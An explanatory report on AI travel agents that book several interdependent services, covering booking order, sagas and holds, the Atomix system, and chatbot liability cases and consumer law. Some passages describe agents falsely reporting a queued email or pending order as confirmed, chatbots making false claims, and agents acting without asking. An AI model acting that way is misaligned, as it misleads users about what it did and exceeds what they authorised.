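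The planning may not have been essential. In a separate test without language models, a set of simple rules completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planner, and took far less computing time. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from those rules would have helped the models equally. Both the planner and the rules started with a list of every way the simulated services could behave, which a travel company wouldn't have for a real hotel.

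## How should an agent handle bookings that depend on one another?

An agent should usually leave the booking that is hardest to undo until the others have gone through. If the user planning the weekend trip buys a nonrefundable flight and then finds every hotel full, they have paid for a journey they may not want to make. They would rather have all three bookings or none, but no agent can guarantee that because the airline, the hotel and the concert venue decide separately. The law may require a company that sells a flight and hotel as a package to bear some of this risk, but here the user buys from three separate suppliers.

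### Why three suppliers can't succeed or fail together

A database can guarantee that either every step of a transaction takes effect or none does. When a bank moves money between two accounts and the second step fails, its database undoes the first. As Mraz, Şerban and colleagues explain in *Tracking State Footprints* (2027), this works because one system stores the data and can reverse every change. An agent changes records at several companies, which would all have to undo their changes together, and an airline has no reason to undo a ticket sale because a concert sold out.

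Retrying doesn't solve the problem either, even with an idempotency key, because resending a request won't free a seat on a full plane. In *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (2014), Pardon and Pautasso note that safe retries would be enough only if no request could fail permanently.

### Holding everything before buying anything

Pardon and Pautasso's own solution is try-confirm-cancel, which works with suppliers that offer holds. Their example is a journey with a connecting flight on a second airline:

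1. The agent asks each airline to hold a seat. Each airline replies with a link to the reservation and the time it expires.
2. Once the agent has both holds, it confirms both, and the airlines charge the customer.
3. If either airline has no seat, the agent cancels the other hold or lets it lapse.

An agent that crashes before it confirms anything does no lasting harm, because every hold lapses by itself. Harm can occur once it starts confirming. Suppose the airline holds a seat until three o'clock and the hotel holds a room until noon. If the agent confirms the flight at 11:59 and reaches the hotel at 12:01, the user may have a flight and no room. Pardon and Pautasso say a person then has to fix the problem. They suggest that the software stop before confirming anything if a hold is about to expire, so that the trip stays unbooked for now but the user loses no money.

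Holds also cost suppliers money. An airline, for example, can't sell a held seat to anyone else. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website that catalogues designs for connecting software systems, airlines therefore encourage firm bookings with lower fares and usually charge heavily for cancelling them. So the agent often can't undo a booking made at the cheapest fare. Many suppliers don't offer holds at all.

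### Booking first and undoing later

An older method, the saga, doesn't need holds. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in *Sagas* (1987) for database jobs that would otherwise tie up resources for too long. A saga is a chain of steps, each with a compensating action that offsets it, such as a cancellation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives developers the example of a program that reserves a flight and a car and then takes payment. If the payment fails, the program cancels the car and then the flight.

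Cancelling a booking can fail because it requires another request to a supplier. The request can time out, or the hotel can refuse it because the deadline has passed. Zhu and colleagues note in their work on evidence-guided recovery that a compensating action may leave some consequences in place even when it succeeds. For example, a guest who cancels a room may still owe a fee.

Agents may also fail to carry out the cancellations. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to book flights for three people in a simulated system that always rejected the third booking. To pass, an agent had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three attempts, and so did one whose prompt explained how to recover. RAC, which logs every tool call and runs the cancellations outside the agent's reasoning, passed two of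 three. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three attempts. Three attempts per method are too few to rank the methods, but the results suggest that deployers shouldn't assume a better model will cancel earlier bookings when a later one fails.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no lasting effects if RAC can't find another tool to reverse them. That is reasonable for a search but dangerous for a nonrefundable ticket, because the software would skip over the purchase that most needs the user's attention.

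The test also oddly required the agent to cancel two good bookings when the third failed, even though the three flights were unrelated. A real group might prefer two seats to none. An agent can't tell from the bookings alone which ones depend on one another. Some users would still want a weekend away without the concert, for example, so the agent should ask before it starts.

### What an agent can't undo

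Whether a saga is a good idea depends on what it costs to reverse each step.

| Reversal | Example | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | A hold, or a room with free cancellation | Early |
| Costly | A room with a cancellation fee | After the free steps, if the order allows |
| Impossible | A nonrefundable fare, or a message to a friend | Last |

Messages are easy to overlook because they are free to send. Suppose the agent tells a friend of the user that the trip is going ahead, and the friend buys a concert ticket. If the hotel booking then fails, the agent can send a correction, but it can't recall the first message or return the friend's money.

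A booking can also move from one row to another as time passes. A room with free cancellation until Thursday evening becomes costly to cancel that night, even though nothing in the agent's records has changed.

When a step is irreversible, stopping automatically can be the wrong response to a problem. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the applicant's full bank history and biometric ID. Security software stops the application, as it should, and the applicant loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman argue that before stopping, the system should let the user choose which loss to accept, and show which steps are complete, reversed, pending or irreversible. Likewise,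 an agent that has bought the flight but can't get concert tickets shouldn't cancel the hotel without asking.

### What the booking order costs

Suppose the airline accepts the order 95% of the time, the hotel 90% and the concert venue 80%, each independently of the others. All three bookings succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, so at least one fails in almost a third of attempts, even though each is likely to succeed.

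Suppose the flight costs 300 euros and is nonrefundable, while the other two bookings can be cancelled for free. If the agent books the flight first, the fare is lost when the airline accepts and at least one of the other providers refuses. This has a probability of 0.95 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.266, so the expected loss is 79.80 euros per attempt.

| Order | Expected stranded fare |
|---|---|
| Flight first | 79.80 euros |
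| Hotel, flight, concert | 51.30 euros |
| Concert, flight, hotel | 22.80 euros |
| Flight last | 0 |

The booking order affects what the user loses if the trip fails, but not how likely the trip is to succeed. The agent must also have actual acceptances before it buys the flight, and it must not treat a timeout as an acceptance.

*Enterprise Integration Patterns* gives two rules for when suppliers don't offer holds: start with the step most likely to fail, and end with the step hardest to reverse. Booking the concert, then the hotel, then the flight follows both rules. Starting with the concert also means fewer cancellations than starting with the hotel, about 0.15 per attempt instead of 0.25.

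The rules conflict if the concert ticket is nonrefundable too. If it costs 80 euros, booking it first would lose 9.28 euros on average, because the hotel or airline might still refuse the booking. Booking the hotel first, then the concert, then the flight cuts the average loss to 2.88 euros. No order reduces the loss to zero, since one of the two nonrefundable purchases has to come first.

If the agent books the flight last, the fare may rise in the meantime. The user pays the increase only when the whole trip succeeds, which happens 68.4% of the time, so the fare would have to rise by about 117 euros (79.80 ÷ 0.684) before booking the flight first became cheaper on average. This assumes the user would still pay the higher fare. The flight might also fill up. If waiting cut the chance of the airline accepting the booking from 95% to 85%, only 61.2% of trips would succeed, but the user would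 still never pay for a flight when the other bookings had failed.

A paid hold can be a good compromise. If the airline charged a nonrefundable fee to hold both the seat and the fare, any fee below 84 euros would leave the user better off than buying the flight first.

Expiring terms can upset the plan too. Suppose the hotel has accepted, its free cancellation ends at six, and at five to six the agent is still in the queue for concert tickets. If there is a 24% chance that the concert venue or the airline will refuse, keeping a 200-euro room past the deadline carries an expected loss of 48 euros. Before six, the agent should ask the user whether to take that risk, and cancel the room if it gets no answer and doesn't already have permission to take it.

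The least realistic assumption is that the three suppliers accept or refuse independently. A big concert fills hotels and planes on the same weekend, so they tend to refuse together. In the extreme case where the concert venue accepts only when the other two would as well, all three bookings succeed 80% of the time. Booking the flight first then wastes 45 euros on average, so the agent should still book it last.

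### Holding back the irreversible step

A deployer can build the ordering into software instead of leaving it to the model. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in February, holds back irreversible steps and can undo reversible ones. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the reservations that succeeded and discards the email.

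Atomix releases the email only when two conditions are met. The software that runs the agent must have declared the group of steps complete, so that no more can be added, and all earlier work on the same bookings must have finished. To check the second condition, Atomix gives each group of steps T a logical time e(T). For each resource r, such as a hotel reservation, it also keeps a frontier, which is the time before which all work on that resource has finished. Atomix settles T only when frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource that T read or might change. If another agent began changing the hotel dates earlier and hasn't finished, the email waits. If that change makes the information behind the email out of date, Atomix cancels the group and tries again.

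Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simpler methods in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 handled 30 tasks in a simulated shop while the researchers made tool calls fail at random. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unfinished cancellations. In the second, workflows failed before an email should have gone out, and the researchers counted the emails that went out anyway in 500 trials.

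| Method | Clean success, 10% fault rate | Clean success, 30% fault rate | Wrongly sent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating | 63% | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 of 500 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 of 500 |

The first two rows are statistically indistinguishable on clean success, but they differ on emails because restoring the agent's saved state doesn't unsend an email. All five methods sent every email that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't achieve its zero by blocking every email. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the competing methods themselves for a common test program, and commercial versions might do better.

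A deployer can get much of the benefit in the last column without elaborate software by making the agent send its messages last. Labelling the tools correctly is harder. When the researchers labelled the email tool wrongly, 300 of the 500 emails escaped. A travel company that labelled a nonrefundable fare as refundable would have the same problem.

While Atomix holds an email back, it returns a "queued" status to the agent. An agent that says "I've emailed your confirmation" at that point is falsely reporting success, so it has to distinguish "queued" from "sent" in its wording.

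Atomix can't make two irreversible steps succeed together. It releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it records which one took effect. Mohammadi and colleagues say that only a commit procedure shared by the suppliers' own systems could remove this limit. An agent that buys a nonrefundable flight and a nonrefundable concert ticket therefore still risks getting only one of them, though good ordering reduces the risk.

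### Money that may already be spent

Bookings can depend on one another through a shared budget even when the user doesn't need all of them. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline whose agent needs 300 hotel rooms for stranded passengers. No single hotel has enough rooms, so the agent negotiates with three hotels on one budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams. The paper's proposed system, Talea, reserves the full cost of each deal before the airline accepts it. Hotel A's 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each take 72,000, and the other two hotels take 58,000 and 52,000, which leaves 18,000.

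Hotel A must then either confirm the deal or close it by its deadline. If the deadline passes and the airline has heard nothing, the airline's software keeps the 72,000 dirhams reserved, because the hotel may have confirmed in time and the message may be late. The software asks the hotel for its decision and releases the money only after verifying that the hotel has closed the deal.

If the software released the money at the deadline, the agent could spend 84,000 dirhams on replacement rooms. If Hotel A's confirmation then arrived, the airline would owe 266,000. Eberhardt and Habiba prove that their rule prevents this if both companies' systems keep accurate records and every purchase goes through them. In a small computer model without the rule, a confirmed booking could lose the money set aside for it.

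This precaution can leave the money blocked indefinitely while passengers need rooms. An agent with a 700-euro limit for the weekend trip faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it doesn't know whether a 200-euro hotel order went through, it should treat only 500 euros as available and tell the user why it can't yet book an alternative that costs more than that.

Eberhardt and Habiba specify a design but do not measure whether it helps. They have built a test version of the system that carries the agents' messages, but not the part that checks budgets and commits money. The budget rule still seems sound because it follows from the uncertainty, though nobody has shown how often it would leave passengers without rooms that another hotel could have supplied.

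### What suppliers would have to offer

Agents can reduce these losses only so far while suppliers sell each booking separately and on their own terms. Mraz and colleagues propose five things that outside systems should offer agents:

- **A shared label for the whole task.** The supplier could use it to find and reverse everything the agent had done for that task.
- **Tentative orders.** An order would take effect only after confirmation, or would at least come with a compensating action.
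- **Conditional orders.** An agent could book a room only if the price was still $180.
- **Declared effects.** Each operation would state whether the agent can safely repeat or reverse it, and how.
- **Private copies.** Agents could try out changes on a copy of the supplier's records and merge them later.

The first four would suit a hotel well. Perera and colleagues have written a small extension to the Model Context Protocol that names the tool for cancelling each kind of booking, which covers part of the fourth. The extension would also need to give the fee and deadline, since "reversible" means little to a traveller without them. Private copies make more sense for the programming tasks that Mraz and colleagues studied than for hotel bookings, because two agents could each plan around a copy of the last free room when only one guest can have it.

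Mraz and colleagues haven't tested these proposals with suppliers, and they don't say how long a tentative order should last. A long hold helps an agent that spends hours assembling a trip, but a hotel with one room left on a busy weekend wants a short one.

Easier cancellation could make agents less careful. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that developers may let agents guess more often if software can easily undo the mistakes, although they haven't measured this. Some of those guesses would leave hotels with rooms they couldn't sell while agents decided. A hotel that expects this will probably offer tentative bookings for only a few minutes, or charge for them.

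## Who is bound by what an agent says?

In the few cases decided so far, businesses that used an AI system to communicate with customers were held responsible for what it told them. The law is less settled when the agent acts for the traveller. The traveller will usually be bound by the orders the agent sends, but the hotel isn't normally bound by what the agent tells the traveller. None of the rulings described below involves one company's agent making a promise that another company has to keep, which is the situation most relevant to the weekend trip.

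### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent the next months emailing the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

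In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt won most of the claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require a promise. A customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. It also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, since a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

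Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because it never produced them in evidence.

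The award was 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. It seems to be $20 too low because the decision contains two $10 errors in adding up the fares.

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt where he would have been without the wrong answer. In this case, that was about the same as holding the airline to what the chatbot had offered, but the two can differ. If an agent wrongly reports a hotel as booked and the user then buys a nonrefundable flight, a misrepresentation claim might recover the wasted fare. Damages for breach of a contract to provide the room would instead start from the extra cost of an equivalent room.

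The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court and handles small claims informally. It decided this one on written evidence, with Moffatt unrepresented and an employee arguing for the airline. In an email to fellow academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. A better-prepared airline would at least have produced its tariff, but it is hard to see what argument would have shown that the chatbot was anything other than the airline's own means of talking to customers.

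### Two German rulings

A more senior court reached a similar result in May 2026. A German consumer association sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, over its website's chatbot, which had described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither had qualified as a specialist. The chatbot also credited them with two specialist titles that don't exist, and offered an appointment after each answer.

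DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that Aesthetify's chatbot was a third party. The company had said that the software worked autonomously, with no human decision behind any particular answer. The judges thought it was enough that Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it talked to customers. They found proof of that control in what the company did after the complaint, when it had the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which stopped the false claims. It made no difference that an outside contractor had set the chatbot up.

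The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question. That could matter when customers coax a booking agent into offering discounts.

The association didn't have to find a customer who had lost money, and nobody received damages. The court banned the false claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each future breach, and made Aesthetify pay 260 euros towards the cost of the association's warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling wasn't final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

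Later that month, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The summaries had wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) points out that the order is only an interim injunction. It also protects a business that Google's system described, not a user who relied on the description.

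A German court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content, although Google says they reflect information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). By the same reasoning, if an AI travel agent rewrites a hotel's cancellation policy and gets it wrong, the mistake might be treated as its deployer's own.

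### What regulators expect

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes the same view as the Hamm court. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on March 9, 2026, it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A hotel that rents its chatbot from a software firm therefore can't tell an unhappy guest to take the complaint to that firm. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

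The authority expects businesses to test agents before using them, have people regularly check the agents' decisions, and fix problems quickly. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect the customers' decisions. Agents must not mislead people, either by what they say or by what they leave out. Telling a customer that a hotel is "booked" when the order is still pending seems to break that rule.

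The guidance also covers companies whose agents shop on a consumer's behalf. In one of the authority's examples, a service's agent finds customers the cheapest deals. The business must disclose how much of the market the agent searched and any limits on the results.

The guidance sets out the regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. It also doesn't settle whether an agent's statement becomes part of a contract. For services, section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes something said "by or on behalf of the trader" about the service a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A hotel's chatbot that promises a late check-in before the guest books would plausibly be speaking on the hotel's behalf, but Muse would not, because it works for the guest.

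In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, which has no exception for AI. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed like a human lawyer, and DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

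Although that case was about how a company advertised its AI, not what the AI told a customer, the same test should cover a deployer whose agent falsely tells travellers that their rooms are confirmed. But consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so a traveller who lost money would need a claim under state law. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no decided American case like Moffatt's or Aesthetify's. The closest were actions alleging that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence.

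### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent with authority can bind the principal to a contract. Authority is actual if the principal has given it to the agent, as when an employer tells an assistant to book a hotel. Authority is apparent if something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

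Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she is allowed to agree to stock new products. It matters that the bar made her its manager, because her word alone shouldn't be enough to bind it. Otherwise, anyone could bind a bar by claiming to manage it.

Software doesn't fit this definition because it isn't a person. AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes, and American courts are unlikely to treat them as independent legal actors. American agency law regards a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so Muse is legally closer to a tool than to a human travel agent.

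The company that runs the software is a legal person and could be the user's agent. It would then owe the user a fiduciary duty, which Stanford Law School describes as a duty to act in the other party's best interests. A booking company that steered users towards hotels that pay it a higher commission might well breach that duty, even if it denies in its terms that it is anyone's agent.

Authority also determines whether a hotel must honour what somebody else's agent says about it. Suppose Google's AI Mode wrongly tells a traveller that a hotel offers free late check-in. By listing its rooms with Google, the hotel has presumably authorised Google to show its rates, but not to promise extras it doesn't offer. To hold the hotel to the offer, the traveller would have to show that the hotel itself did something to suggest that Google could make such offers on its behalf. Otherwise, the traveller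 may have a complaint against Google but not the hotel.

### Contracts made by software

Legislators avoided the puzzle about personhood by writing separate rules for automated contracts. The main US law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction* reproduces, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. If a traveller's agent orders a room and the hotel's system accepts, the traveller and the hotel can both be bound before a human has seen the order.

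The act treats an electronic agent's actions as those of the person using it. Its drafters had simple programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when supplies run low. They expected that software might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. A business can't exclude this rule in its terms.

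The rule works for a person using a website but poorly for a person using an agent:

- A guest types the wrong date into a hotel's booking bot, which books without showing a summary. Section 10 should let the guest out.
- The traveller's own agent picks the wrong Naples. The software made the error, so section 10 doesn't help, and the traveller has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.
- The traveller gives their own agent the wrong date, and it passes the date on to the hotel. A person made this error, but in dealing with their own software, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

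The drafters suggested that businesses use confirmation screens, which give people a chance to catch errors and so take the transaction outside the rule. Their comments don't address what happens when a traveller's agent clicks through the hotel's confirmation screen without the traveller seeing it.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a newer template from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This holds even when the result is unexpected. When a traveller uses Muse to book a room, the user is most naturally the traveller, though one could argue that Meta, which operates the system, also uses it to form contracts.

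Countries can choose whether to include article 8. Under it, a hotel can't rely on an order if the traveller couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the traveller didn't expect it. If an agent orders 20 rooms for one couple, the hotel ought to suspect a mistake, but a hotel in Naples, Florida, has no reason to suspect one when it receives an order for a single room.

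The May 2025 model rules of the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, would protect that traveller better. They cover consumers' "digital assistants", and *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 6 requires the company supplying an assistant to let users either confirm or object to what the assistant is about to do. Article 15 requires the company to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. Under article 22, an action is less readily attributed to the consumer if the assistant departed from what could reasonably be expected. According to the institute, this protection applies whether or not the hotel could have noticed anything wrong.

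The hotel might then lose a sale through no fault of its own. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the rules but thought some of them might go too far and hold back innovation. The rules aren't law, and the institute is now drafting contract terms that companies could adopt voluntarily. That project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, runs until March 2027.

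Attributing an action to someone doesn't determine what that person owes. Muse's messages to the keyboard buyer in Toronto would probably count as Matt Robb's own under rules like UNCITRAL's, because he had let it answer for him. Whether he owed the buyer anything for a wasted evening would depend on other law, which article 7 expressly does not affect.

### Defences a deployer might raise

A deployer facing a complaint might say that the AI made the statement, that the deployer's terms disclaim accuracy, or that the supplier was at fault. This table covers the first two defences.

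| Place | "The AI said it, not us" | "Our terms disclaim accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | A small-claims tribunal rejected it | The airline never produced its terms |
| Germany | The Hamm court rejected it; appeal allowed | Both courts refused to leave the checking to users, though neither ruled on a contract term |
| United Kingdom | The regulator rejects it | An unfair term doesn't bind a consumer |
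| United States | California bars it by statute | Warnings helped OpenAI in a defamation case |

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code came into force on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The word "used" may cover consumers, so a Californian whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list might be unable to blame the agent.

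Disclaimers are a more promising defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and didn't believe the answer. A traveller who relies on an agent's message that "your hotel is booked" is in a different position, because the agent is meant to provide that information.

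The Hamm judges made a similar point. Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The judges saw no evidence of this and noted that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them. Under their reasoning, a clear warning right next to the answer might still protect a company, and would have a better chance of doing so than a sentence in the terms of use.

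European and British law also restrict the terms by listing kinds that may be unfair to consumers, including any that limit a trader's duty to honour commitments made by its agents or make those commitments depend on a particular formality. A clause stating that no reservation is final until a separate email arrives could be one of these if the trader's chatbot has already told the customer that the room is confirmed. It is unsettled whether software counts as one of the trader's "agents" here, because it isn't an agent in the ordinary legal sense. In the United States, the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline claim, but that limits what the regulator will accept and doesn't void the clause between the company and its customer.

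Whether a deployer can defend itself by blaming the supplier should depend on what the agent said. If the agent correctly reported that the hotel had confirmed, and the hotel then gave the room away, the deployer has a good defence to a claim of misrepresentation. Its defence is poor if the agent reported a pending order as confirmed, because that report was false when the agent made it. If the agent guaranteed the room, as in a *porte-fort* promise, the deployer agreed to answer for the hotel's failure. The deployer may also have separate duties to deliver or refund, whatever the agent said.

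Neither Moffatt's case nor Aesthetify's tested this defence, because in both the business with the chatbot also supplied the service. The hardest case would be a false confirmation that the hotel's system sends and the agent passes on unchanged. Under the Canadian test, a deployer that had taken reasonable care shouldn't be liable for misrepresentation. Under German unfair competition law, a court can ban a misleading statement without finding carelessness, so a consumer association might still get an order against the deployer. Even then, the traveller would get no money from the deployer.

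## What must the user be told and repaid when a supplier fails?

When a supplier fails, what the user gets back depends mostly on what the agent bought and which company took the money. A claim over a misleading statement depends on what the agent said, but many refund rules apply even if nobody misled the user. Lawmakers wrote these rules for catalogue companies, tour operators and travel agencies, which also take orders that other businesses have to fill. The rules suit AI agents fairly well, except when it is unclear which company is the seller.

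### Shipping promises in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has regulated shipping promises since 1975. Its Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule covers most goods that people order remotely, and the FTC's *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule* (2014) made clear that this includes orders through apps. The rule doesn't cover services, so it would help a user who asked an agent to buy a suitcase, but not one whose hotel failed to provide the room the agent had booked.

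The FTC gives two reasons for the rule. First, a shop that states a shipping time implies that it has grounds for the estimate, so the statement is deceptive if it has none. Second, a shop that stays silent about a delay changes the contract without the buyer's agreement, and the buyer loses the chance to cancel and get the goods sooner elsewhere.

Suppose a luggage shop's own agent tells a customer on March 2 that a suitcase will ship within three days, although the shop sold its last one a week earlier. A guide by the Federal Trade Commission's staff sets out what the shop has to do:

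1. On March 2, the shop needs a reasonable basis for the three days. This means information that would satisfy a prudent businessperson, acting in good faith, that the promise is true. An agent that relied on a week-old stock list probably doesn't have one. If the agent had given no shipping time, the shop would need grounds to expect that it could ship within 30 days, by April 1.
2. By March 5, the shop must hand the suitcase to a carrier or offer the customer a choice between waiting and cancelling. It should make the offer soon after it learns of the problem, and March 5 is the latest it can do so.
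3. The notice gives a new shipping date, say March 20. Because the new date is no more than 30 days after the old one, the shop may treat silence as consent, provided the notice says so.
4. If the shop can't meet March 20 either, it must ask again before that date. This time silence cancels the order.
5. After a cancellation, the shop has seven working days to refund everything the customer paid, including shipping. It can't give a voucher instead.

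If the shop doesn't know when it can ship, it must say so in the first notice and explain why. The order then lapses on April 4, 30 days after the original date, unless the customer agrees to wait. If the manufacturer has stopped making the suitcase, the shop must cancel the order and refund the customer without offering a wait. It can't send a materially different suitcase unless the customer has expressly agreed.

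When an agent does the selling, what it says about shipping during the sale replaces what the shop's advertising said. In the FTC staff's example, a shop with no stated shipping time has 30 days to ship, but only 72 hours if a sales representative tells a caller that the goods will ship in 72 hours. An agent that improvises "three days" in a chat shortens the shop's deadline in the same way. Hedging doesn't help much, because the staff treat "48 hours most of the time" as a promise of 48 hours every time.

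The shop also can't rely on an order-status page to announce delays, because the customer may not look at it in time. If the FTC sues and the shop has no records of the systems it used to ship on time, the court will presume that the shop had no reasonable basis for expecting to ship on time unless it proves otherwise. The guide gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. A customer who wants the money back without waiting for the authorities has to bring a claim under state law or dispute the card charge.

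### Who the seller is when an agent passes on the order

Shops often take orders for goods that a separate company, called a drop-shipper, sends directly to the customer. If the drop-shipper is late, the FTC's staff hold the shop responsible because it chose both the shipping promise and the company to fulfil it. The staff may decide not to recommend action if the shop took reasonable care, for instance by placing test orders with the drop-shipper and watching for a surge in complaints. A deployer whose agent sells other companies' goods could take the same precautions.

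Amazon's Buy for Me is harder to classify. The stationery seller Angie Chua cancelled and refunded several orders for goods she no longer sold, which is what the rule requires of a seller that will never be able to ship. But Amazon, not Chua, had solicited those orders, so the reasoning about drop-shippers suggests that Amazon was the seller. Yet Amazon's system passed the payment to her shop, and under the rule the time allowed for shipping begins when the seller receives a payment and a complete order. It might be most sensible to hold Amazon to the shipping times it displays and make the shop responsible for the refund, since the shop has the money. However, the rule was plainly not written with such a service in mind and doesn't provide for this split.

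An agent that acts only for the user, such as Meta's Muse, is a simpler case. If Muse buys the suitcase from a shop's website at the user's request, the shop is the seller. But the shop sends its delay notice to the address given with the order. If only the agent reads that inbox, the user may never see the notice, and their silence may be treated as consent to a two-week delay.

### Late deliveries in the EU and UK

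Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive and section 28 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 require the seller to deliver goods, not just ship them, without undue delay and within 30 days, unless the buyer and seller agree otherwise. Neither requires a delay notice like the American one. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer normally has to allow a further reasonable period before ending the contract and getting the money back.

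The buyer doesn't have to allow the seller a further period if delivery by a certain date was essential, and the surest way to establish this is to tell the seller before ordering. The shop has to know about the deadline, not just the user's agent, so an agent that knows its user is leaving on Friday should tell the shop before ordering that the suitcase must arrive by Thursday.

In both places the seller also bears the risk of loss until the goods reach the buyer, unless the buyer arranges a carrier that the seller didn't offer. An agent that booked a cheaper courier on its own initiative could therefore shift this risk to the user.

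### When one company answers for the whole trip

European package travel law goes much further than delivery law. *Directive (EU) 2015/2302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) applies to companies ("organisers") that combine travel services. Article 13 makes the organiser responsible for every service in the package, including those that an airline or hotel performs. In effect, the law imposes a *porte-fort* promise on the organiser, whether or not its agent made one.

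Suppose the airline cancels the weekend flight, which cost 300 euros, and the user has also paid 200 for a hotel and 80 for a concert ticket, all nonrefundable. If the user bought them separately, the airline returns the 300 euros, but the hotel and concert venue can keep the other 280 because they are still willing to provide what they sold. If all three formed a package and the organiser can't replace the flight, the user can end the contract and recover the full 580 euros from the organiser.

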